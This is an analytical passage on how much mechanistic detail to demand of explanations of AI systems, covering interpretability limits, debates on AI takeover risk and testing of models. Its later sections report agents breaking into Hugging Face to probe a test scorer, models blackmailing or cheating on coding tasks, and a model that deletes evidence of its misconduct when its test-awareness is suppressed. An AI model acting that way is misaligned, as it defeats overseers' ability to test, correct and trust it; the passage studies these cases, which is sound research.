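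Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make a program faster, and the agent deletes a slow security check. An engineer might say it did this to get a higher speed score. She can test that explanation without examining the network's internals by changing the scoring so that deleting the check no longer helps. If the explanation is right, the agent should now leave the check in place. If it still deletes the check, she needs another explanation, perhaps that it mistook the check for unused code. She could also read the reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked, but that is weaker evidence because it may not match what the network computed.

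An explanation by aims can therefore be falsifiable and identify a difference-maker, even though it describes no mechanism. The engineer can use it to fix the scoring, but she would need to know more about how the network works to be confident about what the agent will do in situations very different from those she has tested.

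## Limits on mechanistic detail in trained neural networks

An engineer who studies a trained network has an advantage over Hodgkin and Huxley, who couldn't observe the channels in a nerve cell's membrane. She can read every weight, change any number inside the network, and rerun the same input as often as she likes, which nobody can do with a brain. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), many researchers in psychology, neuroscience and AI regard this access as a shortcut to theories of the mind and to safer systems. If they are right, it is fairer to demand a mechanism from a theory about a network than it was to demand one from Newton.

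The paper calls this optimism folklore. Researchers have traced in detail how the small network adds, but large networks present four problems. More than one mechanism may fit the same network, false mechanisms may pass the tests, the search may take too long, and researchers may not have got far yet.

### Two circuits in one network

Suppose a small network takes the positions of two switches and has to say whether they differ. It has four internal units:

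- h₁ is 1 if only the first switch is on, and otherwise 0;
- h₂ is 1 if only the second switch is on, and otherwise 0;
- h₃ is the number of switches that are on; and
- h₄ is 1 if both switches are on, and otherwise 0.

The network computes the score h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ and answers "different" if the score is above ½.

| Switches | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
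| Only the first on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only the second on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both on | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To find the circuit responsible, a researcher might set some of the units to 0 and check whether the others still give the right answers. If she keeps only h₁ and h₂, the score is 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they don't, so the network is always right. The same is true if she keeps only h₃ and h₄. Of the sixteen selections of units, six always give the right answer, and these two pairs are the only ones with no unnecessary units.

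The network compares switches in two ways and adds the results, so nobody can say which pair is the circuit for the comparison, even though nothing about the network is hidden.

A stricter definition doesn't help. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a necessary circuit as a set of units that shares at least one unit with every circuit that can do the job. Here h₁ and h₃ form a necessary circuit, because the network fails without them. Three other pairs also qualify, and none of the four pairs does the comparison by itself.

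Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. If the researcher keeps only h₁ and h₂, the last step could be checking that at least one of them is on, or that exactly one is. The two interpretations agree on every input because h₁ and h₂ are never on together. If she forces both on, the network outputs "different", which fits only the first interpretation. But this test relies on a situation that never occurs when the network is in use.

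Trained networks raise the same problem. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that many algorithms can fit the same network, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). A single algorithm can also fit several places in a network equally well.

This is a limit in principle, since better instruments would still show two circuits. It is fairly harmless, though, because it matters only to a critic who insists on a single circuit. Either pair is enough to predict the network's answers. But predicting what will happen if h₁ breaks requires knowing about both pairs, since a description of h₁ and h₂ alone would wrongly suggest that the network will fail.

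### Tests that are too easy to pass

Researchers often begin with an algorithm that could do the task and then check whether the network uses it. The best-developed way to check comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

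A standard example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) is also the relation between the faces. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons have not. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results.

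To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two diamonds, one with a smiling face and one with a frowning face. The shapes match and the faces don't, so the answer is "no". They also run it on a diamond and a circle, and copy the activity thought to store the shape result from this run into the first. In the algorithm, this swap would change the shape result from "same" to "different", and the answer to "yes". The network passes the trial if its answer also changes to "yes". Its score is the percentage of such trials in which it gives the algorithm's answer.

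The researchers also have to find where the network stores the result, and it is rarely in one neuron. Suppose the comparison of shapes affects the sum of two neurons' activity but not the difference between them. Neither neuron stores the result alone, but researchers can describe the pair by their sum and difference, then copy the sum and leave the difference unchanged. Such a description is called an alignment map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that Atticus Geiger and colleagues could not match the algorithm to individual neurons in a trained network, but could after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity. This rotation is a simple alignment map.

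Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what would happen with more complicated maps. They proved that if a map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network, provided that:

1. the possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can;
2. no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer of the network;
3. in every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible answer;
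4. the network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's steps; and
5. the network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Since each input leaves its own trace, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its trace and then select a pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map works like an enormous look-up table, so the match depends on the map and hardly at all on how the network operates.

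Putnam and John Searle raised a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that, on a naive view of what it takes to run a program, nearly anything runs every program. Others hoped to avoid this conclusion by requiring the physical system to have the same causal structure as the program. The new proof suggests that this requirement isn't enough if people may describe the system however they like.

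Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched untrained models with random weights in 100 per cent of trials. A larger model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start. Untrained models can't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map. Simple linear maps, such as rotations, came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained.

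Researchers could allow only simple maps, but they would need a reason to think that the network stores its results in a simple way. Sutter and colleagues don't think there is a general rule for choosing a map, and they advise deciding case by case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* offers a better reason for restricting the maps. It accepts that a network may, in a minimal sense, run every algorithm that some map can match to it, but holds that an algorithm explains a network well only if it helps people predict what the network will do with new inputs. For instance, a child who has learned to compare relations should still be able to compare them when arrows replace faces. Similarly, a network that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers should be able to do so for prices in both Canadian dollars and Turkish lira.

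This makes the choice of map partly a matter of evidence. When Sutter and colleagues tested one of their complicated maps on names it had not been trained on, it did badly, as we would expect if the map had memorised its training examples.

But simple maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers. One hypothesis is that the model, like a schoolchild, records whether to carry a one, which it would do for 27 + 64 but not for 18 + 11. If so, copying the record from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations could not produce this result reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

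The researchers concluded that the match was spurious. The map had connected two unrelated directions of activity inside the model, one that differs between sums with and without a carry and one that raises or lowers the answer by ten. When they removed both directions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model doesn't use them to add, because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part, just as the switch network could do without h₁. But the researchers could also connect the carry direction to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of adding would need.

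Another experiment tested a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are". A linear map made a language model appear to contain this rule as well. Passing a test is no evidence for a mechanism if invented mechanisms pass it as often as true ones.

This is a limit of the method, and researchers can do a good deal to address it. They can try the same map on an untrained network, on a nonsensical rule and on new inputs, and check whether removing the proposed mechanism makes the network perform worse. Many false mechanisms would fail these tests, though one that passes them all may still be wrong.

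### Searches that take too long

Researchers can start with the neurons instead of an algorithm, and look for a small set that produces the behaviour. This avoids having to guess the algorithm, but a large network has too many sets to try them all. A network of 20 neurons has about a million sets, and one of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

Many searches can be done without trying every possibility, and Adolfi and colleagues asked whether this is true of searches for circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of transformers, and proved that many of these searches are "NP-hard". Many tasks in scheduling and route planning are also NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists,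 because it would provide fast methods for a vast number of other problems, but nobody has proved it impossible.

The hard problems include finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's answer to a single input, and finding a small set of neurons whose removal would change that answer. Finding a small circuit that works for every input is harder still. These problems stay hard for networks with few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximate solution. Even counting the circuits that would work is intractable in general, though it is easy for the switch network.

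The difference between one input and all inputs matters in practice. In the switch network, h₃ alone gives the right answer for three of the four inputs and goes wrong only when both switches are on. A researcher who hadn't tried that input would think she had found the whole circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a set of test inputs can fail on others.

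All of these are worst-case results. They mean that no fast method will work for every possible network, including networks designed to be difficult, but they don't show that the networks people actually train are difficult. The single-input searches belong to the same family of problems as satisfiability, the problem of finding a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Programs for solving satisfiability problems often work reasonably well in practice, and researchers could use them for some circuit searches by translating those searches into satisfiability problems.

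Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They note that existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that aren't faithful. The disagreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because methods would also disagree if a network contained several circuits that worked. The researchers who explained the network that adds worked from the waves in its activity rather than searching through sets of neurons.

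A researcher can also settle for a circuit that gives the right answer for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. To find one, she can remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 steps. In the switch network with only the first switch on, she could remove h₁ and h₂ without changing the answer, but removing h₃ next would change it. She would put h₃ back and be left with h₃ and h₄. This circuit works, and she knows that h₃ is essential to it, but h₄ does nothing for this input. According to Adolfi and colleagues, one popular automated method finds circuits of roughly this kind. They say their results should not "paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

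Any method meant to find the smallest circuit in every network probably faces a limit in principle, but nobody knows how much that limit matters for the networks people use. In an earlier paper, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) connected such results to the dispute over whether to study the mind through its functions or through the parts that carry them out. The results give researchers a reason to begin with a hypothesis about a network's functions, because such a hypothesis tells them where to look. But they need to guard against finding what they expected, as the false carry in Llama 3.1 shows.

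### What researchers have traced

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot simply label each neuron with one role. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the neurons' joint activity.

Two neurons, for example, can represent three features, A, B and C:

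| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three features are arrows of equal length at 120 degrees to one another. When only one feature is present, the two neurons together show which it is. But the first neuron responds to all three, so a researcher could not give a good account of what that neuron stands for. If all three features occur at once, their effects cancel out and the activity is the same as when none is present. The scheme therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together.

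Superposition means that the most useful parts of a network to study may not be the ones its designers built in. Researchers may still be able to understand the network, but they first have to find the directions, often with the sparse autoencoders that Williams and colleagues discuss.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have also tried to trace how such features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes their method. They train a substitute that imitates some parts of a language model but is easier to interpret. They then run a single prompt through the resulting "replacement model" and produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

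The researchers used these graphs to study the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that it uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three different languages, a finding Willison highlights in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Equivalent answers alone would not show this, since a model could produce them by entirely separate routes in each language.

However, the researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. A reader who saw only those examples would think much too highly of the method, just as histories of science lead readers to think too highly of theories without mechanisms.

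Finding satisfying graphs for a quarter of the prompts doesn't mean that researchers have explained a quarter of the mechanism, because each graph covers a single prompt and even a good one can leave out some of the steps. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged for themselves which graphs were satisfying. Since each graph describes the replacement model, they also have to check that the original model works in the same way. They could do this by suppressing a feature in the original and seeing whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

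Low coverage is mostly a limit of present tools and effort. The figure describes what one team could do with one method in 2025, and better substitutes or more work may raise it. It doesn't show whether people could ever understand the mechanisms involved in the other three quarters of the prompts.

### What a critic can fairly demand

Suppose a chatbot tends to agree when users say something false. One theory is that training rewarded it for agreeing with people. Another is that it doesn't know the facts. Neither theory specifies the circuit responsible, and it may be that nobody can find one in a large model. A critic who rejects the first theory for lacking that detail but accepts the second is holding them to different standards.

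She could compare the theories more usefully by asking the chatbot the same questions without stating an opinion. If it then answers correctly, it has evidently learned the facts, which counts against the second theory. She wouldn't need to look inside the network to learn this.

Not knowing the circuit still matters to someone who has to rely on the chatbot, because a fix that works for geography questions may not work for medical ones.

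If every theory fails a demand, that demand can't help anyone choose between them, but critics can make more modest demands that some theories will meet. For example, if a researcher says she has found the circuit that makes a chatbot agree with users, it is fair to ask whether the circuit predicts the chatbot's answers on new subjects and whether her method would have "found" the same circuit in an untrained network, both of which she can check.

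The optimists' point about access is strongest here. Researchers who study networks can compare a trained network with an untrained copy, or remove two directions of activity and restore them exactly. Neuroscientists can't do either with a patient's brain. Through these experiments, network researchers discovered that some of their own explanations were false. Being able to inspect every weight has made it much easier to test a proposed mechanism, but it hasn't given researchers the mechanisms of large networks.

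Knowing how often a method succeeds also helps them judge how much a failed search should count against a theory. Suppose an attribution graph has a one in four chance of showing the mechanism if the theory about rewards is true. That figure is only a guess based on Anthropic's estimate, since this behaviour may be easier or harder to trace than most. Suppose also, as before, that the theory starts with a probability of 0.5 and that a search has a 0.9 chance of finding nothing if the theory is false. A failed search would then lower the theory's probability only to about 0.45.

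## The demand for detail in arguments about AI risk

Nobody has built the AI systems that most theories of AI risk are about, so nobody can inspect one for a mechanism. People who argue about these theories still demand detail from each other. On LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the arguments began, they often do it by asking for a "gears-level" model.

### Gears

The LessWrong post *Gears in understanding* introduced the term for models whose variables constrain one another. It offers three tests:

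1. Does the model lead you to expect particular observations, and if one of them fails to appear, how much else can you infer?
2. How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value?
3. If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the rest?

If a box hides all but the first and last gears in an interlocking row, someone who turns the first gear anticlockwise can't predict which way the last will turn. Seeing which way it turns reveals little more than whether the number of gears is odd or even. If they open the box and count five gears, they can work out that the last must also turn anticlockwise, because neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. If Joe insists that it turns clockwise, either he or this model is wrong, however many people agree with him. If it does turn clockwise, the model must be wrong in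 some specific way, perhaps because one gear slides along a track instead of rotating.

LessWrong's entry *gears level* describes gears-level models as well-constrained. *Is "gears-level" just a synonym for "mechanistic"?* asks whether the site could use the more familiar word instead. The two terms overlap, but someone who understands why we carry the 1 in 25 + 18 passes all three tests, even though arithmetic has no moving parts. The tenant's functional explanation of the thermostat also does fairly well, because if the device compares the room's temperature with 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the heating has to be on. The myth of Persephone has many parts but does badly, because almost any of them could be different.

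So the tests are closer to Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary than to a demand for mechanism. *Gears in understanding* also warns that having gears doesn't make a model accurate, and that a model without them can still be worth using.

### A theory of agents

In late 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a series of written conversations about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought advanced AI would very probably kill everyone. Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was less pessimistic. Much of their conversation on 14 September was about expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky relied on for his forecast.

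The theory describes an agent that assigns each possible outcome a value, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome).

A plan with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth nothing scores 50, so the agent would prefer a plan that is certain to bring 60. One argument for choosing this way is that agents who don't can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny each time to swap her drink for one she prefers, and after three swaps she would have her original drink and three pence less.

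Yudkowsky thinks the theory describes a simple pattern in anything good at achieving goals. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. He argues that the pattern carries over to new situations because it is so simple, which is how a species that evolved on the savanna could get to the moon. He expects an AI trained until it could solve many new problems to show the same pattern. The danger is that such an AI would look for a way round any obstacle to its goals, including people who try to correct it.

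Ngo was willing to accept that the theory was deep, but he thought a deep theory should be useful in unexpected places, and he asked what it had successfully predicted. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have, and he thought advance predictions were the only reliable protection against this.

Yudkowsky answered that most of the theory's predictions sound trivial because people had already made them for shallower reasons. Evolutionary psychologists have the same problem. Their theory predicts that humans enjoy sex, and people reply that this is common sense, though without evolution there would be no reason to expect animals to prefer sex to rolling down hills. Yudkowsky also said that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general problem-solving we have, so anyone forecasting what AI will do has to reason from things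 already known. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that the theory had predicted nothing new about either.

Ngo was asking for predictions, not a mechanism. Newton's theory made predictions without describing a mechanism, and Descartes's mechanism of whirlpools gave the wrong orbits. Yudkowsky seems to have thought Ngo wanted a mechanism, since he complained that Ngo was picturing "a particular collection of gears". Expected utility theory doesn't describe a mechanism, but this would hardly matter if it made good predictions.

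Yudkowsky does accept advance predictions as evidence. In a later conversation with Ngo about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, he counted the model's abilities as some evidence for Dario Amodei's rival view, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about them.

When the September transcript appeared online, Yudkowsky added that Ngo was judging the theory by a standard meant for empirical theories such as Newton's. He said that nobody asks what calculus predicts, and that a better question is how we know that some real thing resembles the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was defined well enough to predict anything outside a few special cases. Otherwise it might only be a suggestive metaphor, like applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows.

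Some readers cited reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as a success for the theory. In its central equation, the Bellman equation, the value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, assuming the best possible actions. DeepMind used it to build programs that play Atari games. This shows that engineers can use the theory to build agents, but not that a network trained mostly to predict text will become one.

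### Bacteria and engines

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, offered a prediction about bacteria. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into B and B back into A, and that each conversion uses up some energy. Wentworth's claim was that we can assign a value to everything the cell uses, including energy, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Let a and b be the values of the two substances, and e the value of the energy used each time. The cell should turn A into B only if

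a + e ≤ b,

and B into A only if

b + e ≤ a.

Adding these gives 2e ≤ 0, which is false if energy is worth anything. So the cell shouldn't do both at once. A cell that did would be like the drinker who pays three pence to get her own drink back. The same reasoning applies to large networks of reactions, where the answer is much less obvious.

Wentworth made this prediction without having seen any results on whether it holds. He also said that if it failed, the cell was probably using the energy to get something else, such as a faster response to changes, and biologists could look for it. If they looked and found nothing, that would count heavily against the theory. Without that last commitment, the theory's defenders could explain away any result.

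Another reader made a comparison with thermodynamics. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of its hot and cold sides. This fraction, called the Carnot limit, is 40 per cent for an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin. If an engine seemed to do better, the reader would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics. The reader had first described this as a limit on all engines, but somebody else pointed out that it applies only to heat engines. An electric motor can turn 90 per cent of its energy into work without violating thermodynamics.

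Anyone who applies a theory to something new has to show that the theory fits it, however well established the theory is. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought sceptics should have to name a relevant difference between AI and the systems the theory already fits. Ngo replied that people also claim deep links between AI and capitalism, or AI and symbolic logic, and by that standard he would have to believe in each link until he had refuted it.

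Ngo seems right that Yudkowsky needs a further argument that training an AI removes its inconsistencies. Bacteria avoid waste because their ancestors competed with others that wasted less. The story of the drinks shows only that an inconsistent agent can lose money. Researchers can test part of the argument Yudkowsky needs, for example by blocking an agent's usual route to a goal and seeing whether it finds another.

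### "How exactly would AI kill us?"

Other critics, when they hear that AI might kill everyone, ask how exactly it would do so, and several writers have answered with scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the AIs use biological weapons and drones. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, most people die from a mould built of mirror-image molecules and from conventional war. In other stories, people gradually lose access to the things they need to survive.

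There are good reasons to ask for a specific scenario. Someone who thinks engineered diseases are the most likely danger can work on vaccines, which wouldn't help against drones. A scenario also shows where an argument moves from what an AI could figure out to what it could do. Even a brilliant AI that knew how to build a weapon would still need a factory and have to wait for supplies.

But any particular scenario is almost certainly wrong, since each added detail makes it less probable. A reader who knows the relevant science may spot a mistake and dismiss the whole argument. That would be too quick if there are many other routes. With ten independent routes, each with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

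1 − 0.98¹⁰,

or about 18 per cent, even though each story taken alone is 98 per cent likely to be false. The routes are probably not independent, though. If all ten require AIs to take over factories without anyone noticing, a good argument against that one step counts against the whole list.

One can replace the mould with drones without changing anything earlier in the story, so the choice of weapon matters little under the second gears test. Neither refuting nor supplying that detail does much to change how plausible the theory is. It is much harder to remove the claims that AIs will become far more capable than people, that they will gain control of physical resources, and that they will want something incompatible with human survival. Critics would do better to ask for detail about those claims.

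People who refuse to give a scenario often compare the situation to chess. Someone who plays Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can be almost certain that he will win. Chess ratings make this precise. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Carlsen's rating is about 2,840, so against a club player rated 1,600 he should average 0.9992.

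The chess comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a forecast always needs a mechanism. But the formula that predicts who will win at chess is a phenomenal model, and people trust it because it agrees with the results of a vast number of games. There is no such record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas humanity would start with the armies, factories and power stations. Carlsen would probably lose to a club player if he started without his queen and both rooks, so critics who ask how an AI could win are partly asking what resources it would start with. The comparison also assumes that the AI would be trying to win, as Carlsen is, but whether an AI would want anything that requires defeating people is in dispute.

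### Unfalsifiable stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training AIs by anything like present methods gives them strange preferences that nobody intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. They think a sufficiently powerful AI would then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They want to know what the theory predicts about existing AIs, not to see an unfriendly superintelligence, and they say the theory is in effect unfalsifiable if it makes no such predictions. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations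 that training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues say one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in the same way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

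The best reply is that the theory is about what AIs will do once they are powerful enough to succeed. Before then, an AI with strange preferences may have good reason to cooperate, or may never have faced a situation in which its preferences and ours lead to different actions. If friendly behaviour now is about as likely on this theory as on its rivals, it is little evidence against it. The comparison with colleagues who bring cookies is also misleading, because we know a great deal about why colleagues do that, and nobody has comparable experience of powerful AIs.

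In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and say that the list looks just like what their theory predicts. But if such behaviour makes the theory more probable, its absence must make the theory at least slightly less probable. They can reasonably say that a blackmail attempt is stronger evidence than a polite conversation, but the polite conversations are still some evidence against the theory.

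Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They say the behaviour on the list is human and not alien, so it supports the opposite conclusion. If that is right, evidence can count against the theory after all. One reader of their essay also pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous.

Yudkowsky has made some checkable forecasts. He told Ngo in 2021 that he wouldn't be surprised to see online companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and these now exist. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale commercially, though he later softened this to a very tentative guess. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars, which counts against that forecast. But the forecast was about timing, and he could still be right about what powerful AIs would want.

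Barnett and colleagues do better when they attack the comparison with evolution, which the book uses to sketch a mechanism. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing of what the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every weight in a network directly, so they think it is more like learning in a brain. People who grow up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest reliably come to condemn it too, so on this comparison trainers should mostly get what they train for.

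### What the optimists leave out

Theories that predict present training methods will keep working should face the same demands for detail. Trainers have finer control than evolution had, but they mostly use it to correct a network's outputs, and networks that work differently inside can produce the same outputs in training. The comparison with learning in a brain is therefore also a mechanism sketch. Like the comparison with evolution, it leaves out how training produces one set of preferences and not another that would have earned the same rewards.

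Barnett and colleagues also rely on the historical record. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much easier to control, because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Barnett and colleagues expect this to continue as AIs pass through many intermediate levels of power. Like the chess ratings, this forecast extends a record without explaining it. The record is good, but all of it comes from AIs too weak to stop people from correcting them, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about AIs that are strong enough to do so. Engineers made cars safer by studying crashes, but that method requires people to survive the failures they need to study.

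Barnett and colleagues are also stricter about their opponents' analogies than about their own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons that will roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them safer. But a few paragraphs earlier, they had used another hypothetical example, about generations of genetically enhanced humans, to support their own view.

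Their optimism can be tested. If they are right, dangerous behaviour should usually appear first in mild forms, and fixes that work on weaker models should mostly work on stronger ones too. A serious failure with no milder precedent would be evidence against their view.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, comes closer to describing how training could produce values. They suggest that when a reward follows an action, learning gives the thoughts that led to the action more influence in similar situations. A baby who gets juice after reaching for it becomes more likely to reach for juice when he sees it. Pope and Turner call these influences shards, and suggest that over time many of them make up a person's values. Turner described how someone might use this idea to build an AI that values diamonds. While the AI was still fairly simple, its trainers would reward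 it for approaching diamonds. Once it became intelligent enough to reflect on its values, it would try to preserve them.

In the same year, Soares objected that this story leaves out a middle stage. He said that rewarding a machine for approaching diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that approaches diamonds. To make it intelligent, trainers would have to reward it for solving many other kinds of problem, and that would give it other goals. His demand for mechanism is fair, because the story could end well or badly depending on what happens at the missing stage. But Soares's own side leaves out the same stage. Shard theory describes how values begin and expected utility theory describes a finished agent, but neither explains how training gets from one to the other.

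### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

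The attack on Hugging Face confirms that agents built with present methods will sometimes go to great lengths to get around a restriction when doing so helps with their task, and that they can do this together. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that if someone wants money and a regulation blocks one way of making it, expected utility theory predicts that she will look for another. The agents did something very similar. But the attack fits reward hacking about as well, in which an AI gets a high score by means its trainers didn't intend, and Barnett and colleagues had already named that as one of the most plausible risks. The attack is stronger evidence against the view that present methods already kept agents within their limits.

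It is still unclear whether the agents had goals beyond the test. An agent whose only goal is its score may stop once it has one, while an agent with lasting goals of its own might continue. Optimists can also say that people noticed the attack and contained it, which is what optimists would expect at an intermediate level of power. However, OpenAI reported that it took until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, to find that its agents were probably responsible.

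Researchers could learn more by repeating the test on an isolated copy of the same systems and telling the agents beforehand exactly how the scorer works. If the agents then left everything outside the task alone, their ignorance of the scorer probably affected what they did in the original test. If they broke in anyway, that would count against METR's explanation, whichever theory of AI risk one prefers.

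## Mechanistic evidence as a condition for trusting an AI system

A company about to release an AI system has to decide whether people can rely on it, and for what. It can do this without knowing which theory of AI risk is true. Some researchers think nobody should rely on a powerful system without evidence about the mechanism behind its good behaviour. This demand is about a decision rather than a theory, so it has more in common with the pharmacist's worry about her sealed refrigerator than with Leibniz's complaint about gravity.

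### What passing a test shows

Suppose a company tests its AI system 100 times and the system behaves well every time. If it misbehaved in 3 per cent of such situations, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 per cent. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it could be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

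But these figures hold only for situations like the tests. Real conditions may include something the testers never tried, such as a paper label on an apple. A system that can tell when someone is testing it may also behave differently then. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

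0.1 × (1 − r).

This is 2 per cent if the system recognises four tests in five, and zero if it recognises them all, in which case another million tests of the same kind would reveal nothing. The company could make its tests more realistic, but it would still need to know whether the system had recognised them, and the system's answers may not show that.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the company's tests of a model it released in 2025. Researchers put the model in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something wrong, such as destroying evidence against itself. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80 per cent of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

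To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers tried to suppress it. They recorded the model's activity at the end of a sentence about an AI being tested and at the end of a similar sentence about an AI having a conversation. Subtracting the second from the first gave them a direction that should roughly represent being tested. They then pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction throughout each scenario.

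In one scenario, the model learns that a scan will soon expose its misconduct and that it can delete the files during maintenance without leaving a record. It normally refuses to delete them. When the direction was suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer didn't mention a test, which suggests that the model can respond to signs of a test without saying so.

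The researchers tried fourteen directions in all, and repeated the experiment on other tests:

| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
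| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Pushing the model along ten random directions produced no misbehaviour in the 100 scenarios, so the researchers probably didn't get their result just by damaging the model. Whether the model recognises a test seems to affect how it behaves, at least in some situations.

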